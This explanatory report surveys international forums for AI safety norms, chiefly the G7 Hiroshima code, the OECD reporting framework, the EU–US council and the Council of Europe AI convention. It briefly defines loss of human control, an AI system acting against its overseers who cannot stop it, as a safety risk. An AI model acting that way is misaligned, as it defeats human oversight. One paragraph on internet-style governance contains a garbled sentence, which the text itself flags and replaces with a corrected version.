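# Which international forums can set shared AI safety norms, and how democratic and human-rights commitments enter them

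## What an AI safety norm is and where one can be made

International AI safety norms are shared expectations about how states and companies should build, test and release advanced artificial intelligence. Only a few are legally binding. Governments negotiate them in forums, which are standing bodies or recurring meetings where states agree on a text, sometimes with companies and civil society. No single forum is in charge. The G7, the OECD (an economic body of mostly wealthy democracies), the Council of Europe, the United Nations and a series of AI summits all work on AI safety norms, and China proposed a new body in 2025.

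*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for countries to work together on AI safety. First, people in one country can suffer from the misuse or failure of a system built in another, so a state cannot protect its residents by regulating its own companies alone. Second, a government that hopes to gain from a lead in AI has a motive to regulate its developers lightly. Both reasons apply most strongly to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability.

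### Four kinds of norm

Norms vary in how precisely they describe the conduct they call for and in what happens to anyone who ignores them. For example, the demand that developers test a model before releasing it can take the form of a principle, a voluntary code, a technical standard or a treaty.

A principle names a goal, such as the one in the OECD's AI Principles of 2019 that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life. A company that takes this seriously will test its models, but the text doesn't specify which tests to run or who should run them, so two governments can endorse it while meaning different things. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of 84 ethics guidelines in which apparent agreement on a few principles hid wide disagreement about what they meant.

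A voluntary code lists actions for a particular group. Under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of 2023, developers of the most advanced systems should look for risks before and during deployment, using tests by their own staff and by outsiders. Companies choose whether to adopt the code, and one that breaks it risks only its reputation. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a reporting system the OECD has since built, through which companies explain how they apply the code. This adds some pressure to follow it. Lawyers call principles and codes of this kind soft law, because they create no legal duty.

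A technical standard is a detailed specification, written by a standards body, that an auditor can check a product or process against. A standard for pre-release testing might specify which dangerous capabilities to test for, how many attempts are enough, whether the model's safeguards are on, and what records the company keeps. Much of this work happens in a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Kerry and colleagues report that the committee had published 21 AI standards by early 2025 and was preparing eight more. Companies follow such standards voluntarily, but legislators can give them legal effect. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has officially cited) is presumed to comply with the law.

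A treaty binds the states that join it. One example is the framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights body of 46 European states separate from the EU, also opened to non-member countries. Under Article 16, each party must require testing "where appropriate" before an AI system's first use, and again after a significant modification. The duty falls on the state, which must decide how to pass it on to companies. Article 3 lets it either apply the convention's principles to private firms or take "other appropriate measures". The convention leaves the content of the tests open, while a voluntary standard can specify it in full detail despite having no legal force.

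*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a longer classification of six categories, including contracts, industry self-governance and domestic laws with effects abroad. International forums mostly produce the four types above.

A text passes by consensus if no member objects, so every member has a veto. A state that signs a treaty endorses the finished text and agrees not to defeat its purpose, but does not yet accept its full obligations. The state formally agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. Once the treaty enters into force, it binds the states that have ratified it.

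The AI convention shows how much time can pass between these steps. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, its Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The EU signed on 5 September 2024 and ratified twenty months later, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed no ratification by either as of mid-June 2026. The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

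### What safety covers, and where human rights come in

"Safety" in these negotiations covers three kinds of danger. Misuse is when a person uses a working system to do harm. For example, Ho and colleagues pointed to models that could help design toxic chemicals or write malware. Malfunction is when the system fails at its task, which matters more as people use it for more things they depend on. Loss of human control is when a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it.

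Protecting human rights and democracy differs from safety work, which assesses how severe and how likely a harm is, usually across a whole population. A right belongs to a particular person, who can claim it even when the technology works perfectly. For example, police may violate peaceful protesters' rights by tracking them with a face-recognition system that makes no errors. Protecting democracy also means protecting institutions. Under Article 5 of the convention, states must seek to protect judicial independence, fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely.

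The two jobs often coincide. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank emergency patients, and the model underrates heart attacks in women. This is both a malfunction and discrimination, and one pre-release test with results broken down by sex would reveal both. If nobody detects the error, the model repeats it with every patient. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge".

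Safety and privacy conflict when companies monitor users. Ho and colleagues include monitoring after release among the protocols for responsible deployment. But to catch the one user who is assembling instructions for a pathogen, a company has to examine the conversations of a great many people who aren't. Its chance of stopping an attack improves as it reads, stores and passes more of these conversations to the police, but its users lose more of their privacy.

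International human-rights law offers a method for handling such conflicts. Its core is a set of treaties that followed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified. Under these treaties, states must not violate rights themselves and must protect people from violations by others, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, but these are soft law. AI most often affects the rights to privacy, equality, freedom of expression, a fair hearing, a remedy, and participation in public affairs.

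A few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. States may limit most of the others if the limit passes the proportionality test: it must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, and do no more harm than good. For example, a state that wants data from a company's monitoring of conversations needs a statute, because the company's private policy is not a legal basis. Preventing mass killing is plainly a legitimate aim. Necessity is harder to show, because a narrow automatic filter for a few dangerous topics might catch nearly as much as storing every conversation. If it does, blanket storage fails the test; otherwise, a court still has to weigh the extra protection against the intrusion on everyone else. The test mostly rules out less targeted ways of pursuing safety, and rarely requires a government to choose safety or privacy outright.

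### One central body or many

Researchers were debating whether a single institution should govern AI well before current models existed. Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked for an answer in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020).

Part of that history favours a central body. The World Trade Organization (WTO) grew so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no central body, and they have sometimes worked against one another. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, countries replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that contribute to climate change. A single body is also cheaper to attend, which matters most to poorer states and campaign groups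 that cannot send someone to every meeting.

One drawback of a central body is that it takes a long time to negotiate. Negotiators needed three years to write the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and it took another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26% tariff cut in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, it may discredit later and better attempts. Strict rules also keep states out, so broad membership requires looser rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement cut back its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

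Cihon and colleagues were unsure how to judge forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to whichever venue promises the best result. Rich countries used it to move intellectual-property rules into the WTO over developing countries' protests, while opponents of landmines used it to leave a stalled negotiation and win a ban elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether to have one, that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, and that fragmentation would persist for now.

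Guey and colleagues cite an inventory of more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2023 survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Some newer work treats this spread across many institutions as a strength. Kerry and colleagues compare it to the internet, which has no central governing body and where traffic can route around a broken node. Their best evidence is the Hiroshima code, which began with seven governments and had the support of 49 more by early 2025. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), a report on a meeting of 140 officials and experts, also favours strengthening existing forums over building new ones, with middle powers (states other than the United States and China that have some diplomatic or technical weight) as bridge-builders.

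The internet comparison seems to me-too norms what it cannot be to enforcement.

*Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. The paragraph should read as follows.*

The comparison holds better for spreading a norm than for enforcing one. A message needs only one open route, so extra routes help it get through. But a safety rule can fail because one capable developer stays outside it, and each additional forum gives developers another place to look for an easier rule. Kerry and colleagues themselves warn that companies can exploit differences between national regulations. Ho and colleagues offer a more useful starting point by asking what sort of institution suits each job, such as building scientific consensus, setting standards, monitoring compliance or widening access to AI. Several forums can then share the work, as long as each is suited to its part.

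### Five tests of a suitable forum

This literature suggests five tests. A suitable forum includes those whose conduct must change, can decide fast enough, has expertise and access to models, makes decisions that are binding or followed up, and both involves affected people and considers their rights.

A safety norm for frontier models must change the conduct of a few companies and the governments with authority over them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes choosing the summits' core members by criteria such as national AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers, and including the companies too, if only as observers. A forum can have nearly every state as a member and still fail to change that conduct if the states with authority over the companies ignore it.

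Whether a forum can set norms fast enough depends on how quickly the technology changes, and the treaty record above is not encouraging. Experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, rated cooperation through the UN well below other options, which the study links to doubts about how quickly and effectively the UN can act. The survey measures only opinion, but it is consistent with the tariff figures, which suggest that small groups tend to finish negotiating sooner.

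Expertise is scarce, and access to AI models is scarcer because developers control them. Ho and colleagues feared that even an international safety project staffed by leading researchers might struggle to get adequate access. Velasco and colleagues noted that the hosts of the first AI summits knew the subject well, but later hosts might not.

A safety norm can get its force from law, but follow-up, such as deadlines and reporting, sometimes also helps secure compliance. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to present their risk-management frameworks at the next summit, in Paris, which gave them a deadline and an audience. Parties to the AI convention must report on their measures within two years and set up independent domestic oversight. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies the lack of binding international enforcement as a central weakness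 and proposes regular public assessments, so that withdrawing would damage a country's reputation.

Affected people can be heard through their countries or as individuals. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* calls for countries that use AI but build little of it to participate in setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards. For individuals, the convention says states must, where appropriate, consider the views of people whose rights a system may affect, and must give them an effective way to complain.

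These tests conflict. Adding members makes a forum more representative but slows its decisions, and strict follow-up may drive away the states whose developers matter most.

### The main forums

Guey and colleagues compared fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments and found that those that admit members based on shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to all give more room to sovereignty and development. China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would be open to any sovereign state. In June 2026 they found that it had a name, a host city and a stated purpose, but no specified decision rules. The table also includes the G20 because its leaders have repeatedly issued statements on AI, as the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence* records.

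| Forum and founding date | Members | United States and China | Decision rule | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 (1975) | Seven large industrial democracies; the EU also takes part | United States only | Consensus | Soft law |
| OECD (1961) | 38 states; 44 governments in its AI partnership in early 2025 | United States only | Consensus | Soft law on AI |
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council (2021) | The EU and the United States | United States only | Agreement of both sides | Soft law |
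| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Open to the 46 member states, the EU and non-members that helped draft it; others by invitation | United States signed in 2024; China outside | All parties must accept an amendment | Binding on parties once in force |
| G20 (1999) | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Both | Consensus | Soft law |
| UN General Assembly (1945) | 193 states | Both | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions; often consensus | Resolutions on AI are soft law |
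| AI summits (2023) | States and companies that the host invites | Both have attended; each has declined to sign some declarations | Each participant decides whether to sign | Soft law |
| ISO/IEC joint committee on AI (2017) | Standards bodies from 59 countries in early 2025 | Both | Consensus-building, then a vote of national bodies | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
| WAICO (proposed 2025) | Any sovereign state, under the proposal | China leads it | Unspecified in June 2026 | Unspecified in June 2026 |
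| US–China talks on AI (2024) | The two governments | Both | Agreement of both sides | Depends on the text they agree |

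## The case for letting democracies go first: the G7, the OECD and the EU–US council

A small group of democracies could write the first detailed safety norms for frontier models and let other countries join later. Supporters expect governments that already accept the same basic rights to argue less about aims, which could let them move sooner to specifics, such as which tests a developer must run. Most of the leading AI companies are also in these countries.

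Shamir and Khullar, two analysts at the policy research institute RAND Europe, make this case for the G7 in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025). They argue that its members largely control the AI supply chain and already cooperate on security. They want members to study dangerous capabilities together, coordinate what companies disclose, design export controls jointly and share intelligence about attacks that use AI. Intelligence sharing in particular is hard to imagine in a forum open to every country, because a government won't give details of an attack to the state it suspects of launching it.

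Figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI support the claim about control. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Everyone else, including the other six members of the G7, has only about 10%, so a club of democracies covers most of frontier AI only while the United States takes part.

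Why would outsiders follow rules they didn't write? Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, points to finance in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to write standards against money laundering. Countries on its blacklist have trouble doing business with foreign banks, so governments far outside the G7 change their laws to stay off it. Wheeler's other example is the Basel Committee, whose capital rules national regulators enforce on banks. (He dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, but central bankers from a slightly larger group of countries founded it in 1974.)

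In AI, access to the best models could be the equivalent of access to banks. After the G7 summit of June 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a US-led forum of democracies whose safety standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

### The OECD's AI Principles

The best evidence that others will follow comes from the OECD, whose members adopted their AI Principles in May 2019. Under five of these, everyone who builds or runs AI systems should use AI to benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, explain their systems well enough for people to challenge the results, keep the systems secure and safe, and answer for how they work. Five further recommendations are for governments, and include funding research and preparing workers for change.

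The following month, the G20 endorsed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's text, including the passage on human rights and democratic values. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so both accepted language that others had written. Egypt later adhered to the OECD text itself. The principles spread impressively far, but this also suggests how little they required, since none of these governments had to change its use of AI at home.

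The OECD revised the principles in May 2024. Developers and users should now have ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The revision also covers false information that AI amplifies, which should be tackled in ways that respect freedom of expression.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a more concrete effect. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use nearly the same words, and the US standards agency NIST adapted an earlier version for its voluntary risk framework. A shared definition gives regulators a common starting point and spares companies from having a product count as AI in one country and as ordinary software in another, although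 it doesn't make any system safer.

### The EU–US Trade and Technology Council

The European Union and the United States tried to work out more of the detail through the Trade and Technology Council, which they set up at a summit in Brussels in June 2021. European commissioners and US cabinet members chaired the council, which had ten working groups of officials. At its first meeting, in Pittsburgh that September, both sides backed "trustworthy AI" and criticised authoritarian governments for experimenting with social scoring, in which the state rates citizens by their behaviour.

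The EU and the United States were already diverging on regulation, with the EU drafting a binding law and the United States relying mostly on voluntary guidance. The council's joint roadmap of December 2022 concentrated on tools that both could use despite this difference: shared terminology, cooperation in international standards bodies, and common ways of measuring and tracking AI risks. Shared terminology matters because a company can't reuse its test results across the Atlantic if European and American regulators define "robustness" differently. Experts from the two sides published definitions of 65 terms in May 2023 and an expanded edition in April 2024.

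At the May 2023 meeting in Luleå, Sweden, officials also proposed a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, which could serve as a stopgap until the EU's law took effect. The G7 soon took up that work. In November, Brookings (2023) still listed the council with the G7 and the OECD among the economic forums discussing AI.

The council held its sixth and last ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, where ministers announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute on how to evaluate models. The meetings stopped after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Shamir and Khullar note. A joint EU–US statement on trade in August 2025 covered AI mainly as a traded good, with the EU saying it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In 2026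 the two sides discussed AI at the G7 and in Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains that the EU joined in June, but neither is an EU–US body for AI safety.

The council's list of terms is still available, and the idea of a code survives in the G7's version. Its work on measuring risk left the least behind and produced no common test that developers have to pass. The council had no permanent secretariat, so its work depended on ministers wanting to meet. The OECD has a permanent staff, which probably helps explain why the G7's code is still in use.

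### The Hiroshima code and what companies report

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, where they said that technical standards should reflect "shared democratic values" (Global Government Forum, *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*). By December their ministers had adopted principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of 11 actions for developers of the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should test models, watch for misuse after release, share information about incidents, publish what a system can and cannot do, guard it against theft, help people recognise AI-generated content, and protect personal data. Companies should also not develop AI in ways that undermine democratic values, and the code refers them to the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

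At first, nobody outside a company could easily tell whether it was following the code. So in 2024 the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring this, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025. It contained 39 questions for each company under seven headings, including risk evaluation, security and incident management, and the OECD published the answers.

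OECD staff check that a company is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions" and that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD may remove a company that stops reporting or whose conduct contradicts its report. Since staff don't verify the reports, they would probably need a journalist, regulator or whistleblower to reveal the contradiction.

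Companies and other organisations filed 25 reports under the HAIP reporting framework in 2025. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. Nine of the reports came from Japan and seven from the United States, but none came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, all G7 members. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework had used it.

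Most answers were too general to check. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether the tests worked. Most companies also failed to separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" and so invited a yes with little explanation. Some developers of the most capable models relied on links to their own policy documents and stayed vague about how those policies worked in practice. The reports were also hard to compare because some covered a whole company and others mixed company policy with details of particular models.

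*G7 AI transparency reporting*, an OECD summary of 20 early reports, says that writing them helped some companies clarify who was responsible for what. Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty. Their concern is reasonable, because without checks a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it, but it is also a reason to introduce checks. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, and what the auditor found.

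The OECD released a second version in May 2026. It combines tick-boxes with written explanations, separates model developers from companies that use other firms' models, and adds questions about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports from June to September.

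The new format makes it easier to find gaps. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, and that 20 of those have specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing an agent together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach. This gap is serious because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do real damage with access to a company's payment system. These findings rely on the companies' own accounts. The OECD (2026) designed the update to bring in small and medium-sized firms, whose reports raise the total but contain little information about frontier models.

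Binding EU law could improve the evidence that companies give in their public reports. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA compared the new questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that the EU rules cover the subjects of 80% of the questions. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the rules, which is a little under half of the full set. A company that has gathered evidence for European regulators can reuse some of it in a public report.

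### The Évian summit

The G7's next test came at its June 2026 summit in Évian, France. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic switched the models off for all users (The National, 2026), and access did not return until 1 July. The other leaders therefore arrived with new evidence that Washington could cut off their countries' access to frontier AI without consulting them.

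France had invited about a dozen technology executives to a working lunch with the leaders on 17 June. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips, with China excluded, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, as quoted in Axios' *New global order* (2026).

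European leaders were more immediately concerned with access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes talks about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions, partly to strengthen their cyber defences. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest.

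Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, announced afterwards that a number of democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share information about security. He said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) that ministers were to finalise the plan in September. The leaders put much less in writing. They adopted nine statements, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, but none devoted to frontier AI. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they told finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information. Another statement covers children's safety online, including their use of chatbots. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although the OECD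 had launched the new reporting framework alongside a G7 ministerial meeting less than three weeks earlier.

Wheeler thinks governments should accept the executives' offer of common standards, provided that civil society and governments help write them and someone enforces them. Otherwise, he warns, companies would get uniform technical rules while governments merely looked busy. His list of subjects includes audits of company conduct, fair access for app developers and open access to computing power, much of which is competition policy. A body that covered only these subjects would still have to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for and whose rights to protect.

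### Who is left out, and who is in charge

Most of the world has no seat at the G7, and China's absence is a practical problem as well as a question of fairness. Experts at the July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. If democracies adopt strict rules that raise the price of their models or delay their release, some customers will move to models the rules don't cover. Bitter (2026) adds in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that excluding China leaves the group's claim to universal legitimacy unsettled.

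Supporters can reply that these groups keep involving more countries. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries that support the Hiroshima Process, up from 49 in early 2025, though the newer figure may include the G7's own members. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part in the Évian summit, which the Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) interprets as a move from exclusive summits towards selective coalitions with middle powers. The Financial Action Task Force eventually admitted China, in 2007. In each case, however, the newcomers joined after the founders had set the terms, and an invitation to endorse finished terms is of little use to a country that wants to help draft them.

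Even G7 participants are considering other options. Linford reports in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (2026) that twenty countries and the EU asked the UN in September 2026 for an AI watchdog with powers to verify compliance, while OpenAI promoted a US-led alternative.

Another objection is that the G7's presidency rotates, so a different host shapes the agenda each year. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted six commitments on AI at the 2023 summit, 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, but only eight of the 47 recognised any risk. Canada's presidency had turned the discussion towards growth and the adoption of AI. The OECD provides some continuity, because companies kept filing reports whatever the leaders discussed, but its staff can only maintain a norm and can't make the leaders strengthen it.

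The G7's dependence on Washington is a harder objection to answer. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to Newsday, Macron welcomed the Americans' recognition that such models could be dangerous but called their response "strictly nationalist". Bitter describes governments that want to cooperate more closely with the United States but are also spending heavily to reduce their dependence on it.

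The episode can also support the case for a club. If there were an agreed safety standard, American officials would have less reason to cut off allies who met it. But this works only if the United States limits its own freedom to act, for example by publishing the conditions for trusted partners and promising access to any country that meets them. It made no such promise at Évian. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that no binding commitments emerged there. Without such a promise, common standards could give allies new duties without making their access any more secure.

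### Applying the five tests

The members of these forums have much of the world's computing power but represent relatively few of its people. They include the governments with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral, but the forums have no power over Chinese developers.

They can also move quickly. The G7 produced the full Hiroshima package in about seven months, far less time than the treaties in the previous section took. Agreeing on how to monitor the code and opening the reporting framework took another fourteen months, which suggests that even a small group slows down when it moves from listing good practices to examining what companies do.

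The members have plenty of expertise, but the United States has most of the access to models. Tanner and colleagues note that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The OECD receives only written answers. *G7 France*, a publication prepared for the Évian summit, contains a proposal for G7 members to accept one another's pre-release assessments of high-risk AI agents, which could spread the benefits of testing. A government would then not need to test every system itself, although it would have to trust the country that did.

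Follow-up on the Hiroshima code is weak, since a company that breaks it can lose only its reputation and its listing on the OECD's website. The code seems to lack the backing that Wheeler's financial bodies have, because regulators and banks act on those bodies' standards.

The texts' commitments on human rights are stronger than the arrangements for carrying them out. The OECD Principles and the Hiroshima code both refer to human rights, but none of the seven headings under which companies report mentions them. The early reports showed that companies often worked with governments and universities and less often with civil society. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaigning research group, joined the Hiroshima process's community of partners only in October 2025, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* describes the group as one of the first civil-society members. People harmed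 by an AI system cannot bring a complaint through the reporting framework. Under the OECD's separate guidelines for multinational companies, they can take a case to a national contact point, a government office that can mediate between them and the company but cannot order it to pay compensation or change its system.

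## The case for a binding human-rights treaty: the Council of Europe convention

The EU–US council stopped meeting after a change of president, and letting it lapse broke no rule. People who favour a treaty want to make that kind of retreat harder. A voluntary code lasts only as long as governments choose to maintain it, but a treaty still binds a country after an election unless the new government formally withdraws. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has long wanted a binding instrument on AI that covers companies as well as governments and includes ways to ensure that states carry it out.

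A treaty based on human-rights law can also use the answers judges have worked out over decades about what counts as harm and who may complain about it, which negotiators would otherwise have to agree on from scratch. In 2023, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia because Moscow police had used face recognition to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had carried a cardboard figure of another protester on the metro. The judges applied the rights to privacy and free expression in the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights and needed no special law on AI. But the case also illustrates a limit of binding law. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine, and the Russian government was ignoring new judgments.

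### A treaty-making body separate from the EU

The Council of Europe is based in Strasbourg. Since 1949 its members have agreed on more than 200 treaties, protocols and charters, according to Europe Watchdog's *Council of Europe Treaties*, and people can take a member state to its human-rights court. It is separate from the European Union, which has its own court and can pass laws that apply directly in its 27 countries. All 27 also belong to the Council of Europe, as do 19 others such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Ukraine, but the Council cannot legislate for any of them. It drafts treaties, and each state decides whether to join.

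A preparatory committee outlined a possible AI treaty in December 2021, and a second committee then negotiated it. Eleven states from outside the Council took part: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia, the Holy See and five Latin American countries. No African country took part, nor did China or India. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

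### What the convention requires

The convention aims to make everything people do with an AI system, from its design to its retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the purpose as applying each state's existing obligations to AI, and the convention creates no new rights. The drafters took the definition of an AI system from the OECD, and a state can make it more specific in its own law.

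Most articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures. A country whose privacy or equality law already meets the requirement can therefore keep that law unchanged, and official guidance or court rulings may also count as measures. The measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely, which Marcu (2024), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, calls a risk-based approach.

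Seven principles follow: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Some have fairly concrete implications. Transparency includes ways of identifying AI-generated content, and safe innovation means letting developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. The drafters deliberately kept the wording general so that countries with very different legal systems could apply it. The duties to protect democratic processes are looser still, because states need only adopt measures that "seek to" do so. The explanatory report suggests defending elections against foreign cyberattacks and dealing with disinformation, without changing the existing rules on free expression.

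The articles on remedies are more specific. Suppose a welfare office stops a woman's benefits because an AI system flagged her claim as fraudulent. Under Article 14, the state must make sure that the office documents the system, that she gets enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority with the power to handle her complaint. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which in the drafters' view should include review by a human. If she talks to a chatbot, the office should normally tell her that it is one. However, these safeguards apply only when a system "significantly" affects human rights. Her right to contest the decision also requires that the system at least "substantially informed" it, and each state decides what both terms mean.

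Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a safety regime. It requires testing, monitoring of systems in use, record-keeping, and measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks to human rights and democracy. The explanatory report advises assessors to consider how long a harm would last and whether it could be reversed, and mentions giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. The Council has since adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing these risks. Each state must also consider whether to suspend or ban uses that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

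Each country must have an independent body with enough powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This could be an existing data-protection or equality authority. The explanatory report even allows an oversight unit inside a government department, if it is sufficiently distant from ministers and legislators.

The parties supervise one another through a Conference of the Parties, in which each is represented. The conference will receive their reports, discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes. It has no fixed timetable; the Council's secretary general calls a meeting when necessary, or when a majority of parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for one. Its recommendations are not binding, and the treaty gives it no power to inspect an AI developer, fine a state or hear an individual's complaint.

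### The choice over private companies

The full convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a city's welfare system. A state must also address the risks from all other companies' use of AI, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

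This clause was a compromise. The United States wanted a treaty that covered public bodies and left each state free to add companies. It had no general federal law on AI, and a treaty that imposed duties on its developers would have been much harder to get through the Senate. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies included. The EU was about to regulate them through its AI Act, so it had little to lose and stood to gain if competitors elsewhere faced similar rules. The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 still listed rival options in brackets, five months before the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty.

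The declarations so far differ a good deal. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do the same through the AI Act for companies that sell or use AI systems in its territory. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", and its digital ministry described the convention as a set of principles for public-sector AI, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025). Switzerland has yet to declare, but the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) describes talks about carrying out the treaty partly through voluntary industry pledges, codes of ethics and standards.

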